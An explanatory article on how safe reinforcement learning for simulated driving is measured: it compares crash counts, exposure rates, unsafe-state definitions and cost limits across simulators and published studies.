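# Crash counts, unsafe-state visits and cumulative reward as measures for safe reinforcement learning in layered driving simulations

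## The experiment: a learning driver, a layered controller and a simulated road

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Safe reinforcement learning deals with cases where errors can do harm, during training or afterwards. Driving is one such case, and because a program learning to drive makes many mistakes, researchers train it in simulation. They usually compare results by how often the car crashes, how often it enters a state they have labelled unsafe, and how much reward it collects.

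### One drive, step by step

A task from highway-env, a small open-source driving simulator, has all the parts of such an experiment. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the simulator, describes a four-lane highway with 50 other vehicles, on which the learner should drive fast and avoid collisions. Each drive lasts at most 40 seconds, and the learner observes the traffic and chooses an action once per second.

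The state is the whole situation at one moment, including every vehicle's position, speed and heading. The learner's observation rarely includes all of it. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) introduced another simulator, MetaDrive, which gives the learner 240 distance readings with a range of 50 metres, the car's own speed and steering, and the direction of the next checkpoints on its route. A truck 60 metres ahead is part of the state but is missing from this observation.

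A step is one cycle in which the learner observes, chooses an action and receives a reward. The five actions in the highway task are moving one lane left, moving one lane right, speeding up, slowing down and making no change.

At each step, the simulator computes a numerical reward from a formula the experimenter wrote. Under the Farama Foundation's default settings, the reward for speed rises linearly from 0 at 20 m/s to 0.4 at 30 m/s, and a crash adds −1. The defaults also include a bonus for keeping right and rescale the total, but this example leaves both out. A car that holds 25 m/s receives 0.2 per step.

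An episode is one simulated drive, from the reset until some rule ends it. The return, or cumulative reward, is the sum of the rewards in one episode. For a car that holds 25 m/s to the end it comes to 40 × 0.2 = 8. For a car that drives the same way and crashes in its tenth step it comes to 9 × 0.2 − 1 = 0.8. Most learning algorithms work with a discounted version,

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward of the first step and the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the value that Li and colleagues use, the uneventful drive is worth about 6.6 instead of 8.

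The policy, or controller, is the rule that turns observations into actions. It may be a hand-written program or a trained neural network. Learning here means adjusting the policy to increase the expected return, which is the average return over all the random ways an episode can go.

Training and evaluation produce separate numbers. In training, the learner has to try actions it currently rates poorly, because otherwise it would never find out that those ratings were wrong. In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, De Cooman and Suykens (2025) describe the two usual methods. A learner that picks from a list of actions takes a random one with some small probability, and a learner that sets a continuous quantity, such as a speed, adds random noise to the value. Researchers typically reduce this randomness as training goes on. In evaluation, they hold the policy fixed and normally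 switch the randomness off. A crash in evaluation can therefore be attributed to the policy, whereas a crash in training may have been caused by a random action.

The amounts of driving in training and testing also differ greatly. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, trained a driver for 10 million steps, roughly 12 days of non-stop driving, and tested it over 25 episodes for each combination of task, town and set of weather conditions. They trained it in a town with 2.9 km of streets and tested it both there and in a second town it had never seen. Whether the learner has seen the test road before can affect the result. Li and colleagues found a large performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar roads when a learner had trained on a single map, and the gap closed as they added maps.

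### Two layers of control

A human driver decides to change lanes and then spends several seconds steering. Many driving controllers divide the task in the same way, with a high-level policy that picks a manoeuvre and a low-level controller that steers and brakes until the manoeuvre is over.

Such a manoeuvre is called an option, and it has three parts. The start condition determines the states in which the option is available. The inner policy turns observations into steering and braking while the option is active. The end condition determines when control returns to the high-level policy, which then chooses the next option.

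*WiseMove* (Lee, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2019) presents a research framework with this structure, built at the University of Waterloo. The test scene is an intersection with up to six other vehicles, where every vehicle must stop fully before crossing. The car is not allowed to turn. It has five options: keep lane, stop, wait, follow and change lane. "Follow" requires a vehicle ahead, and "change lane" is unavailable in the stop region and the intersection. An option ends when the manoeuvre succeeds, the car collides or breaks a traffic rule, or time runs out.

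The traffic rules are written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. One rule amounts to "at all times, if the car is in the intersection, the intersection is clear". A monitor checks the rules at every time step, both during and after learning. In a successful crossing, the high-level policy might make four decisions (keep lane, stop, wait, keep lane), while the inner policies issue many steering and acceleration commands.

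Lee and colleagues first train each inner policy on its own manoeuvre for a million steps, then train the high-level policy for 200,000 steps to choose among the manoeuvres. An optional search procedure, added to the trained policies, simulates possible continuations before each choice and takes the option that is safest in simulation. They report collisions and broken traffic rules as separate percentages.

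Either layer can be learned while the other is programmed. In highway-env, the learner picks among the five manoeuvres, and programmed speed and steering controllers carry them out, although Farama Foundation's *Actions* also describes an option for direct control of throttle and steering angle. In *Hierarchical Program-Triggered Reinforcement Learning Agents For Automated Driving*, Gangopadhyay, Soora and Dasgupta (2021) instead use a hand-written program to decide when to turn or change lanes, and learned policies to do the driving. The program also keeps the car stopped at a red light, since they reason that this doesn't need to be learned.

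De Cooman and Suykens let the learner choose among programmed options and include a safety forecast in the condition for starting one. A lane change is available only if every state interpolated between the present one and the predicted end of the manoeuvre passes a braking test, which compares the stopping distances of the leading and following cars. If both cars can brake at 5 m/s², a leader at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop and a follower at 30 m/s needs 90, so the gap must exceed 50 metres plus a fixed margin. The option ends if the forecast becomes unsafe partway through the lane change.

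The layers operate on different time scales. According to Farama Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, one decision in highway-env typically covers 15 frames of simulated physics, so a full 40-second episode contains 40 decisions and 600 frames. A lane change in De Cooman and Suykens's controller takes about 5 seconds, so only about eight would fit in an episode of that length. The number of crashes per "step" is therefore ambiguous unless "step" is defined as a frame, a decision or a lane change.

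### Four ways to make learning safer

In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) group the definitions of "safe" they found under four headings: consistent performance, respect for safety constraints, an objective that matches what people really want, and the possibility of human intervention. Comparisons of driving controllers mostly concern the second, which has four common approaches.

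The simplest approach is to include a crash penalty in the reward. Li and colleagues, for example, subtract 5 points for a crash and add 10 for reaching the destination. With this approach, enough reward for speed or progress can offset the penalty for a crash.

A constraint keeps the two accounts apart: the experimenter charges a separate cost C for safety violations and looks for the policy that will

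maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E stands for the expected value and d is the cost limit per episode. A widespread method (the Lagrangian method) trains on R − λ(C − d) and adjusts the weight λ along the way, raising it while the cost is above the limit and lowering it, never past zero, once the cost is below.

A shield sits between the policy and the car, and blocks or replaces actions that it classifies as unsafe. Gangopadhyay and colleagues use their hand-written program as the shield, while De Cooman and Suykens clip each requested change of speed or position to the range that the braking test allows.

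De Cooman and Suykens include a backup emergency option, available in every state, that takes over when no acceptable choice is left. It slows the car as fast as the safety bounds permit, holds the car's position in the lane, and returns control after one step.

Penalties and constraints change what the learner aims for, but the car can still crash while it is learning. A shield or a backup can protect the car from the first training step if its forecasts are right. However, the crash count then measures the learner and its safeguard together, so a poor learner with a good shield can have about as few crashes as a good learner.

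### What the simulators simulate

Four open-source simulators come up again and again in this work, and they model rather different things.

highway-env models cars that move along lanes. By default it computes only the geometry of their motion, with friction as an optional extra. Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists ten tasks, among them merging, parking, crossing an intersection and overtaking against oncoming traffic.

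MetaDrive assembles new roads at random from blocks such as curves, ramps and roundabouts, and can also import recorded traffic. A physics engine moves the chassis and wheels. Li and colleagues gave up photographic realism to gain speed, and report that the simulator runs at 300 frames per second on a standard PC.

CARLA simulates towns in three dimensions, with buildings, weather, pedestrians and camera images. The 2017 version had only cameras and two artificial sensors that delivered perfect depth and object labels. *CARJAN* (2025), which works with the later version 0.9.15, also mentions simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distance by laser. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls CARLA a standard platform for developing and benchmarking driving algorithms. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stopped at 10 million training steps because such realistic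 simulation takes so much computation, though hundreds of millions of steps are common in the field.

SUMO is primarily a traffic simulator. *SUMO at a Glance*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes a road network through which every vehicle follows its own route, and Eclipse SUMO's *Simulation of Urban MObility* promotes it for large networks. Li and colleagues list it among the simulators without realistic vehicle dynamics.

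Crash rates from two of these simulators are hardly comparable, even when the learning algorithm is the same, because a simulator that leaves out friction or pedestrians also leaves out the crashes that involve skidding or hitting a pedestrian.

### Choices that come before any number

Even within one simulator, the experimenter has many decisions to make. Most of the settings in MetaDrive's *RL Environments* concern reward, cost and the rule that ends an episode. The experimenter has to settle the following before reporting a crash rate.

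- What counts as a violation. Li and colleagues compute a crash rate from collisions with other vehicles and treat driving off the road as a different failure. Their cost also covers obstacles, buildings and the sidewalk, and charges 1 for every time step of contact. A car that scrapes along a sidewalk for three steps therefore has a cost of 3 and no crash.
- At which layer the counting happens. If a five-second lane change contains three unsafe seconds, a count by seconds gives three and a count by manoeuvres gives one. If the shield blocks a dangerous action, the car has done nothing wrong but the policy has. And in a controller like WiseMove, a training-time count that starts with the high-level policy leaves out the five million steps in which the inner policies were learning to drive.
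- When episodes end. Li and colleagues use both of the obvious rules: in their test of driving on new roads a crash ends the episode, and in their safety task the car drives on and pays the cost. The first rule allows one crash per episode at most. In highway-env a crash ends the drive and so does the time limit, but by default leaving the road does not.
- What is random. SUMO is deterministic unless the user asks for something else. In WiseMove the same state and the same commands always lead to the same next state, so that all variation comes from where the other vehicles start and from the learner's own random trying. MetaDrive can scatter obstacles and add noise to the sensors. Training has its own randomness on top of this, which is why Li and colleagues repeated every experiment with five seeds (the numbers that fix the random draws of a run) and De Cooman and Suykens trained each of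 their controllers with ten.

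## Counting crashes

A driving simulator records contacts, positions and orientations at every step. To turn these into a crash count, the experimenter has to decide which events count as crashes, when one event ends and another begins, and what amount of driving to divide by. These choices differ between papers, even though the resulting measures often have the same name.

### Which events count

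Experimenters usually define a crash as contact, rollover or leaving the road. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), which compares twelve ways to reward a learning driver in CARLA, counts contact with vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and fixed structures. Straying more than 3 metres from the lane centre ends the drive but does not count towards the collision rate. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) counts rollovers because its simulated car races over open terrain, where the danger is tipping over.

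Counting only collisions favours a controller that swerves off the road whenever a collision is imminent, so road departures need at least a separate count. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also separates the two in its reward, deducting 3.5 points for a collision and 0.75 for driving off the road.

A combined collision count can hide the most serious kinds. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports collisions per kilometre for a ready-made driving model on two sets of CARLA routes. The model collides with vehicles about a third more often on the validation routes than on the training routes (1.63 against 1.21), and with pedestrians nearly seven times as often (0.20 against 0.03). A combined figure would barely show the increase in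 pedestrian collisions.

A severity threshold changes the count even more. *Safety-Prioritized, Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Traffic Flow Optimization in a 3D City-Wide Simulation Environment* (2025) reports 424 serious collisions and 5,082 total collisions between vehicles for the same baseline traffic. The trained model cut serious collisions by 75% and collisions between vehicles and other objects by 96%, so the size of the improvement also depends on which collisions are counted. These counts all exclude near misses, which need graded measures of danger.

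### One contact or several

Most collisions in that city simulation resolved within 10 to 15 seconds. A program that checks for contact ten times a second would count a ten-second contact 100 times. *DriveVLM-RL* ends the episode at the first contact, which prevents repeated counting. GPUDrive, the simulator in the study of scene perturbation, removes a car once it has collided, with the same effect. If the car drives on, the experimenter has to decide how long it must go without contact, say one second, before another touch counts as a new crash.

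Averages can mislead in the same way. *DriveVLM-RL* also reports the car's speed when it crashes. In testing, this speed is averaged over crashes. In training, it is averaged over all steps, with a zero for every step without a crash, so one crash at 40 km/h in 1,000 steps gives 0.04 km/h. ASAP-PPO, one of the methods compared, has a training value of 0.04 km/h, and *DriveVLM-RL* takes this as evidence that the car hits things at very low speed. That doesn't follow, because a few fast crashes would give the same value.

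### Crashes that other cars cause

The collision rate in *DriveVLM-RL* includes rear-end and side collisions, so a car that waits correctly at a red light and gets hit from behind counts as having crashed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) provoke such crashes in adversarial tests and count every collision, whoever caused it. When the learner's car comes close, a car in the next lane may force its way over, with a probability of 1/9 if it drives aggressively and 1/27 if it drives cautiously. On a multi-lane highway, the paper's own controller has a collision rate of 0% in ordinary traffic and 13.4% in adversarial traffic.

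Some of those crashes may have been unavoidable, and the rate can't show how many. Counting them all is still reasonable because the rule is simple, it doesn't require deciding who was to blame, and driving well includes avoiding crashes caused by other drivers' mistakes. Counting only crashes the controller "caused" would also miss those where it brakes abruptly and is hit from behind. The full count works for comparing two controllers as long as both meet the same traffic.

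An experimenter who wants both figures could report the total number of crashes, then count separately those in which the learner's car had kept a safe distance throughout. Yan and colleagues already compute such a distance. Their calculation is much like the braking test of De Cooman and Suykens but also allows for reaction time.

### Crashes per episode, hour or kilometre

A crash count means little without its exposure, the amount of driving it is divided by. For example, controllers A and B might each drive 100 episodes, with A covering 50 metres per episode at 5 km/h and B covering a kilometre per episode at 36 km/h. B would then drive 20 times as far as A in the same number of episodes.

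| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 10 | 40 |
| Total distance | 5 km | 100 km |
| Total driving time | 1 hour | 2.8 hours |
| Crashes per episode | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Crashes per hour | 10 | 14.4 |
| Crashes per kilometre | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Controller A has a quarter as many crashes as B per episode and somewhat fewer per hour, but five times as many per kilometre. If the purpose of the car is to get somewhere, distance is the natural measure of exposure. At these rates, a 10-kilometre trip would involve 20 crashes with A and 4 with B. Crashes per episode are a fair comparison only when all episodes cover the same route and the controllers mostly finish it. Crashes per hour, or per simulation step, make slow cars look safer.

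*DriveVLM-RL* reports training results in which the ranking of two learners reverses depending on whether collisions are measured per episode or per kilometre. TIRL-SAC receives −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, while Revolve-auto uses a reward formula that came from a language model. TIRL-SAC collided in 8.3% of episodes and Revolve-auto in 93%, but TIRL-SAC had 130.77 collisions per kilometre and Revolve-auto had 0.81. On average, TIRL-SAC covered 14 metres per episode and Revolve-auto covered 1,284.

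The crash rate also depends on the method of averaging. Suppose a car crashes after 10 metres in one episode and drives 990 metres without a crash in another. Pooling the episodes gives a rate of one crash per kilometre. Calculating a rate for each episode (100 and 0 crashes per kilometre) and averaging the two gives 50.

Averaging the crash rates of individual drives, which gives very short drives too much weight, may explain why the per-kilometre figures in *DriveVLM-RL* don't match its averages for collisions and distance. For TIRL-SAC, 0.083 collisions in 14.18 metres comes to about 6 per kilometre, far below the reported 131. The discrepancy also changes how the paper's own method ranks against Revolve-auto. *DriveVLM-RL* reports 1.61 collisions per kilometre for its method, twice the figure for Revolve-auto, but dividing average collisions by average distance gives 0.14 for its method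 and 0.72 for Revolve-auto. Adding up all crashes and all kilometres before dividing is more reliable, because very short drives then carry little weight.

A "collision rate" can be calculated over video frames instead of an amount of driving. *ReactDrive* (2026), which presents a model that generates video of the road ahead, defines its collision rate as the percentage of sampled frames in which a detected vehicle overlaps the area directly in front of the car.

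Distance doesn't measure how hard the driving was, either. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Density Network* (Baheri, 2020) tested trained highway-driving agents with 6 to 24 other vehicles on the road and found more collisions as traffic grew. A crash rate per kilometre therefore has to be reported with the traffic density.

### During training and afterwards

A training-time count is the total number of crashes from the learner's first step to its last, while an evaluation-time rate measures how often one fixed controller crashes in separate test episodes.

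*RACER* mainly addresses the number of crashes during training. Its learner predicts a range of possible returns for each action and chooses actions by the average of the worst ones. If nine in ten predicted outcomes are worth 100 and the tenth is worth 0, the ordinary average is 90, but the average of the worst tenth is 0. Several networks make these predictions separately. Where they disagree, as they tend to in unfamiliar situations, the predicted worst outcomes become worse, so the learner avoids those situations. The learner also starts with a low speed cap, which rises only as far as the predictions for faster driving remain good.

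Stachowicz and Levine trained this learner and several rivals with five seeds each, for 250,000 steps per seed. The car had to reach a series of random goal points as fast as possible, and a rollover ended the episode with zero reward. On flat ground, their learner rolled over 69 times on average (standard deviation 4), against 287 (35) for soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm. On bumpy ground, the figures were 100 (9) and 363 (56). Once trained, their learner was also faster, at 6.81 m/s against 5.87 on flat ground and 4.59 against 4.23 on bumpy ground. They extrapolated the count for one planning-based rival from 25,000 steps, so its figure of 1,000 rollovers on flat ground is less certain than the others.

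Removing the speed cap raised the number of rollovers on flat ground from 69 to 108 and left the final speed about the same. The count reflected caution during learning, which the finished driver's speed did not show. But a total doesn't show how safe the finished driver is. A learner that rolls over 100 times in its first 50,000 steps and never again has the same total as one that rolls over every 2,500 steps to the end. A plot of the running total shows the difference, and Stachowicz and Levine include one for flat ground.

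Yan and colleagues report both kinds of figure. Their learner chooses among speeding up, slowing down, holding speed and changing lanes, and CARLA's built-in controller carries out the choice. Up to 11 networks propose actions, and a gate based on the safe-distance rule checks the proposals in turn until one passes. They trained each method for 500,000 steps of an eighth of a second, about 17 hours of driving, in episodes of at most 320 steps. They tested on a two-lane road with 100 episodes per condition, and on motorway ramps with ten runs of 100 episodes.

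Their training figure is the share of training episodes without a collision. It is once described in the text as a number of collisions, but values between 0 and 1 fit only the share. The table compares it with the same share in deployment, meaning the test episodes after training. "Plain learner" is a standard network with a collision penalty. "Expert takeover" lets a programmed driver override unsafe behaviour. "Adapted action checking" carries out the highest-rated action that passes a safety test. Yan and colleagues extended this older method to fit ramps and multi-lane roads.

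| Task | Method | Collision-free in training | Collision-free in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane road | Plain learner | 0.0% | 8.6% |
| Merging | Plain learner | 0.0% | 97.3% |
| Exiting, adversarial traffic | Expert takeover | 91.8% | 75.1% |
| Exiting, adversarial traffic | Adapted action checking | 83.4% | 85.8% |
| Exiting, adversarial traffic | Gated networks (Yan and colleagues) | 100.0% | 92.7% |

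The plain learner crashed in almost every training episode on both the two-lane road and the ramp, yet after training, one of the resulting drivers almost always crashes and the other almost never does. In adversarial exiting, expert takeover is safer than adapted action checking during training but less safe afterwards. The gated networks had no crashes during training in any of the three adversarial tasks, but they crash in 5 to 7% of the test episodes. Yan and colleagues' conclusion that their method remains collision-free in both training and deployment holds only for the tasks with ordinary traffic.

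### Whether simulated training crashes matter

A crash in simulation hurts nobody and breaks nothing. Researchers disagree about whether crashes during simulated training then belong in the results at all.

Researchers who count crashes are concerned with learning on real machines. Stachowicz and Levine note that a crash during real training can damage the vehicle and that a person has to reset it. They treat the simulated count as a stand-in for crashes in real training. They also trained a real one-tenth-scale car on a figure-eight course, where their method failed twice during training and the standard algorithm failed four times. Two of the standard algorithm's failures happened above 2 m/s, while none of their method's did. Their method also did better in simulation, but the numbers from the real car are far too small to confirm the fourfold difference found in simulation on flat ground.

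Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) take the same position in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for a similar reason: violations may happen while a system collects data outside a simulator. In five small simulated tasks, none of them driving, they record both cumulative violations during training and the probability that the final policy produces an unsafe episode. They explain that the two measures can conflict because a cautious learner explores less and may never discover a safer route. In their aircraft task, a cautious shield kept the learner on the first tolerable route it found, and the final policy was not the safest.

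Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, take the opposing view. They think one of the main reasons to use a simulator is that a learner can try unsafe policies there, and crash, at no real risk. They define a policy as safe if its expected cost in the real environment stays within a limit, regardless of how often earlier policies crashed in simulation.

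Tangri and Calliess focus on the gap between simulation and reality, and they propose a test for it. A controller already known to be safe keeps operating in the real environment and records what happens. The test then reweights those records to estimate the cost the new controller would have incurred. If the old controller brakes in some situation with probability 0.8 and the new one with probability 0.4, a record containing only that braking decision gets a weight of one half. The test uses the reweighted costs to compute an upper bound on the new controller's expected cost, and the new controller goes into service only if the bound is within the limit. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the weights stay below a known maximum. It does not depend on the quality of the simulator, though a poor simulator increases the amount of real data needed.

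*SPiDR* (2025) likewise treats unsafe interactions in simulation as useful experience and requires safety from the first contact with the real world. In *SafeAPT* (2022), a robot starts with a repertoire of policies from simulation and keeps learning in the real world, where the method tries to keep violations low. Under this approach, crashes during training still need to be counted, but only those that happen in the real world.

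The disagreement is largely about what happens after the experiment. If the learner will keep learning in a real vehicle, the crashes it has while learning matter, and a final crash rate omits them. If a fixed controller goes into the vehicle, crashes during simulated training don't directly affect anyone's safety. Stachowicz and Levine suspect that fewer failures during training lead to better finished drivers, which would be a reason to count training crashes even for a fixed controller, but that benefit should also show up in the evaluation. The merging results of Yan and colleagues are another reason not to substitute the training record for that evaluation.

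A study that forecasts crashes during real-world learning should report the cumulative crash count over a stated number of steps and the severity of the crashes. The simulated learner should have the same prior training, exploration method and safeguards as the real one, because crash counts from an untrained network are a poor guide to those of a vehicle that can already drive competently. A study of a controller that will no longer change should report crashes per kilometre in new test episodes, preferably under conditions that differ from those in training.

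### Low counts from cars that barely move

TIRL-SAC's reward is −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, so the best possible return is 0. The agent can easily get close to this by standing still, since a parked car is seldom in a collision, and this is a serious problem for learning.

A method can have few crashes because the car barely moves. The clearest example in *DriveVLM-RL* is VLM-SR, which rewards the car when the camera image resembles a description of the goal. Of the twelve methods, it has the fewest collisions per episode (0.024), the fewest per 1,000 steps (0.192) and the longest average time between collisions (about 869,000 steps), but it averages only 1.49 km/h and 53 metres per episode. Among the crash measures, only the rate per kilometre (42.73) reveals the problem. Stachowicz and Levine found a similar result with a simulated running robot. One rival algorithm fell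 only 14 times in training, close to the 11 falls of their own method, but its final speed was 0.03 m/s, compared with 9.61 m/s for theirs.

Average speed is useful here but can mislead, and it is more informative alongside distance. *DriveVLM-RL* says that TIRL-SAC "barely moves", citing its 14 metres per episode, yet gives its average speed as 15.2 km/h. At that speed a car covers 14 metres in under four seconds, too soon for the rule that ends an episode after 90 seconds of near-standstill to apply. Many of its drives may have ended because the car left its lane, which the collision rate does not count. This is only a guess, because the averages cover three training runs that may have gone differently.

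Completion rates are the most direct measure of whether the car did its task. In the exiting task of Yan and colleagues, expert takeover is collision-free in 97.8% of test episodes but takes the exit in only 0.10%. Their gated networks are collision-free in 100% and take the exit in 80.2%. The collision-free rates are only about two points apart, so crash counts alone would not show that expert takeover almost never leaves the motorway. Completion also needs a careful definition. In the merging task, expert takeover succeeds in 89.3% of episodes but is collision-free in only 48.2%, so at least 41% of episodes must count as successes despite a crash. Reporting the share of episodes completed without a crash would avoid this.

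Combining crashes and completion in a single score brings back the incentive to stop. As *SimLingo* (2025) explains, CARLA's public leaderboard multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for every infraction. If a car has one collision per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route, and the factor is 0.6 per collision, it scores 20 × 0.6² = 7.2 by stopping after two kilometres but only 100 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6 by finishing. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes this effect, which is strongest on long routes, and uses a normalised version of the score for those routes.

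## Visits to unsafe states

A car can run a red light without hitting anything, or follow a lorry too closely to stop in time. Neither event adds to a crash count, so many experimenters also label certain states as unsafe and count how often the car enters them.

Researchers count visits to unsafe states mainly because crashes are rare. Suppose a controller crashes in one of every 1,000 episodes. A test of 100 episodes will contain no crash about 90% of the time, and a controller that crashes five times as often will still pass without a crash about 60% of the time. If the first controller comes dangerously close to another car in one of every ten episodes, the same test will contain about ten such events on average. Observing ten crashes would take around 10,000 episodes. Unsafe states are also useful in training, because a penalty for driving too close can teach the controller to keep its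 distance before it has hit anything.

The extra events gained by counting visits to unsafe states help only if those visits are related to crashes, which depends on how the experimenter defines the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

### Where to draw the line

The simplest way to label a state unsafe is to set a threshold on distance or speed. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of simulated robot tasks in which a robot incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit or enters the area around a hazard. Each speed limit is based on how fast the robot runs when nothing restrains it. For a four-legged robot, the limit is 2.62 m/s at the easiest level and 1.31 m/s at the hardest, so running at 2 m/s is safe at the easiest level and unsafe at the hardest. Only the threshold differs between these levels, so the robot is no more likely to fall over at the hardest one.

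A fixed distance doesn't work well for driving, since ten metres is plenty in a car park and far too little on a motorway. A common alternative is time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car doing 30 m/s that is 40 metres behind one doing 20 m/s has a time to collision of 4 seconds, and the experimenter might label anything under 3 seconds unsafe. But two cars both doing 30 m/s have an infinite time to collision, even if they are one metre apart.

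Formal rules avoid this by asking what would happen if the car in front braked. The best known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. For one car following another, it requires a gap of at least

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the following car and u that of the leading car. The following car reacts after a time ρ, during which it may still accelerate at a, and then brakes at b or harder. The leading car brakes at B at most. De Cooman and Suykens's braking test is the special case with no reaction time and equal braking.

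Under a stricter definition, a state is unsafe only if the car can no longer avoid a crash. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. Identifying one exactly requires checking every manoeuvre still open to the car against a forecast of what other road users will do, which is hard in traffic.

These definitions can differ widely. The table applies them to a car travelling at 30 m/s behind one travelling at 20 m/s. The thresholds and braking rates are illustrative, and the last row assumes the rear car has no room to steer around the one in front.

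| Label | Assumptions | Unsafe below |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision under 3 seconds | Both cars hold their speed | 30 m |
| Braking test | Both brake at 5 m/s² | 50 m |
| RSS distance | One second of reaction time with acceleration at 2 m/s², then braking at 5 m/s²; the leader brakes at 8 m/s² | 108 m |
| Crash unavoidable | The leader holds its speed; the follower brakes at 8 m/s² immediately | 6 m |

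At a gap of 40 metres, the car is safe according to time to collision but unsafe according to both the braking test and RSS. The same driving can therefore produce no unsafe-state visits or many, depending on which test is used.

Almost every visit to the 6-metre zone ends in a crash, so counting those visits adds little to counting crashes. A car may spend half its time inside the 108-metre zone, which produces plenty of data, but nearly all of those visits end harmlessly. Counts based on RSS distances, like crash counts, also include events the controller did not cause, such as another car cutting in and making the gap unsafe.

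Where no formula is available, a neural network can learn the label from examples. Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016) did this early on in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, using the racing game Assetto Corsa. They had access only to the screen images, not the game's internal data, so they couldn't compute distances directly. A human instructor deliberately alternated between driving well and driving on or beyond the edge of the road. Images of the car on the road and facing the right way got the label 1, and all others got −1. The trained network, which they called a safety network, scores each new image between −1 and 1, and a state counts as unsafe if its score falls below a set threshold. A second network, trained to imitate a human driver, then drives until the danger is over.

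Learning the label from examples helps because a person can often recognise danger without being able to define it. However, the label's accuracy depends on those examples. Hilleli and El-Yaniv's tests had no other vehicles on the road, so their network had no examples from which to learn about traffic. The learner may also enter dangerous situations unlike any the instructor showed. If the network misses these, the count of unsafe states could fall without the driving becoming safer.

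### Steps, visits and episodes

Once every step has a label, the experimenter has to turn the labels into a number. Let uₜ be 1 if the state at step t is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, with u₀ = 0. The cost of an episode, C, is the sum of its per-step costs. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, C is the number of unsafe steps.

Suppose two controllers each drive ten episodes of 100 steps. Controller A is in an unsafe state for one step in every episode. Controller B drives nine episodes without entering an unsafe state, then spends 50 consecutive steps of the tenth too close to the car in front. The cost limit is 25 per episode.

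| Summary | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of visits | Σ uₜ(1 − uₜ₋₁) | 10 | 1 |
| Share of steps | Σ uₜ / number of steps | 1% | 5% |
| Share of episodes with any visit | episodes with C > 0 / all episodes | 100% | 10% |
| Average cost per episode | Σ C / number of episodes | 1 | 5 |
| Average excess over the limit | Σ max(0, C − 25) / number of episodes | 0 | 2.5 |

A looks ten times worse than B by visits and by episodes, but B looks five times worse by steps and is the only one to exceed the limit. The right measure depends on the danger. Tailgating is risky for as long as it lasts, so the share of steps is a sensible measure. Most of the risk in pulling out in front of another car comes at the moment of pulling out, so the number of visits is better. A car that hovers around a 50-metre threshold can enter the unsafe zone every other second, so, as with repeated contacts,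 the experimenter has to decide how long the car must stay out before its next entry counts as a new visit.

All of these except the cost-based summaries treat every unsafe state as equally bad. A graded cost distinguishes between them. For speed limits, Tomilin and colleagues offer either a fixed cost for every step above the limit, which is their default, or a cost proportional to the excess speed. With a limit of 25 m/s and one step per second, a car that does 26 m/s for ten seconds has a cost of 10 under either rule. A car that does 40 m/s for one second has a cost of 1 under the fixed rule and 15 under the proportional one. The proportional rule is closer to most people's idea of dangerous speeding, but its total is harder to interpret, since 15 may mean one second at 40 m/s or fifteen seconds at 26 m/s.

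Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) use a summed cost for driving in *SafeDreamer*. Their learner models its surroundings to predict future rewards and costs. They trained it in MetaDrive for 4 million steps and assigned a cost of 1 to every step in which the car was in a collision or off the road. For comparison, they trained PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with safety built into the reward.

| Method | Share of drives that reached the destination | Cost per episode |
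|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | 100% | 2.2 ± 0.1 |
| PPO with a shaped reward | 72% | 14.1 ± 6.2 |

SafeDreamer's car reached its destination in all ten test drives but spent an average of about two steps per drive in a collision or off the road, which arrival rates alone would not have shown. The average number of unsafe steps doesn't show how those steps were spread across drives. An average of 14.1 could come from scraping a barrier for about 14 steps in every drive, or from getting stuck for 141 steps in one drive and having no unsafe steps in the other nine. The average also doesn't separate hitting vehicles from leaving the road. Huang and colleagues trained and tested on the same road, changing only the positions of the other vehicles, so the result applies to a familiar route.

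This MetaDrive cost covers failures that have already happened. In a second driving experiment, on a racing track, Huang and colleagues measured danger short of a crash by adding 1 to the cost for every step in which a wheel skidded. Their learner had an average cost of 0.04 per episode. A similar learner without any safety mechanism averaged 580 and earned less than 2% more reward. A crash count could not have shown that difference if both cars stayed on the track.

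To measure safety during training, Huang and colleagues also use the cost rate, the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. If each step has a cost of 0 or 1, the cost rate is the share of training steps spent in unsafe states.

### Measures built on a cost limit

Much recent research aims only to keep the cost within a limit, not to bring it down to zero. The usual limit in the benchmark tasks is 25 per episode. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a controller can be in an unsafe state 2.5% of the time and still count as safe. In this literature, a "violation" usually means exceeding the limit, not a single visit to an unsafe state.

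Three papers from 2026 propose or use measures of how far, how often and for how long a learner exceeds its limit during training. Most of their tests used simulated robots, some shaped like cars, and none used road traffic.

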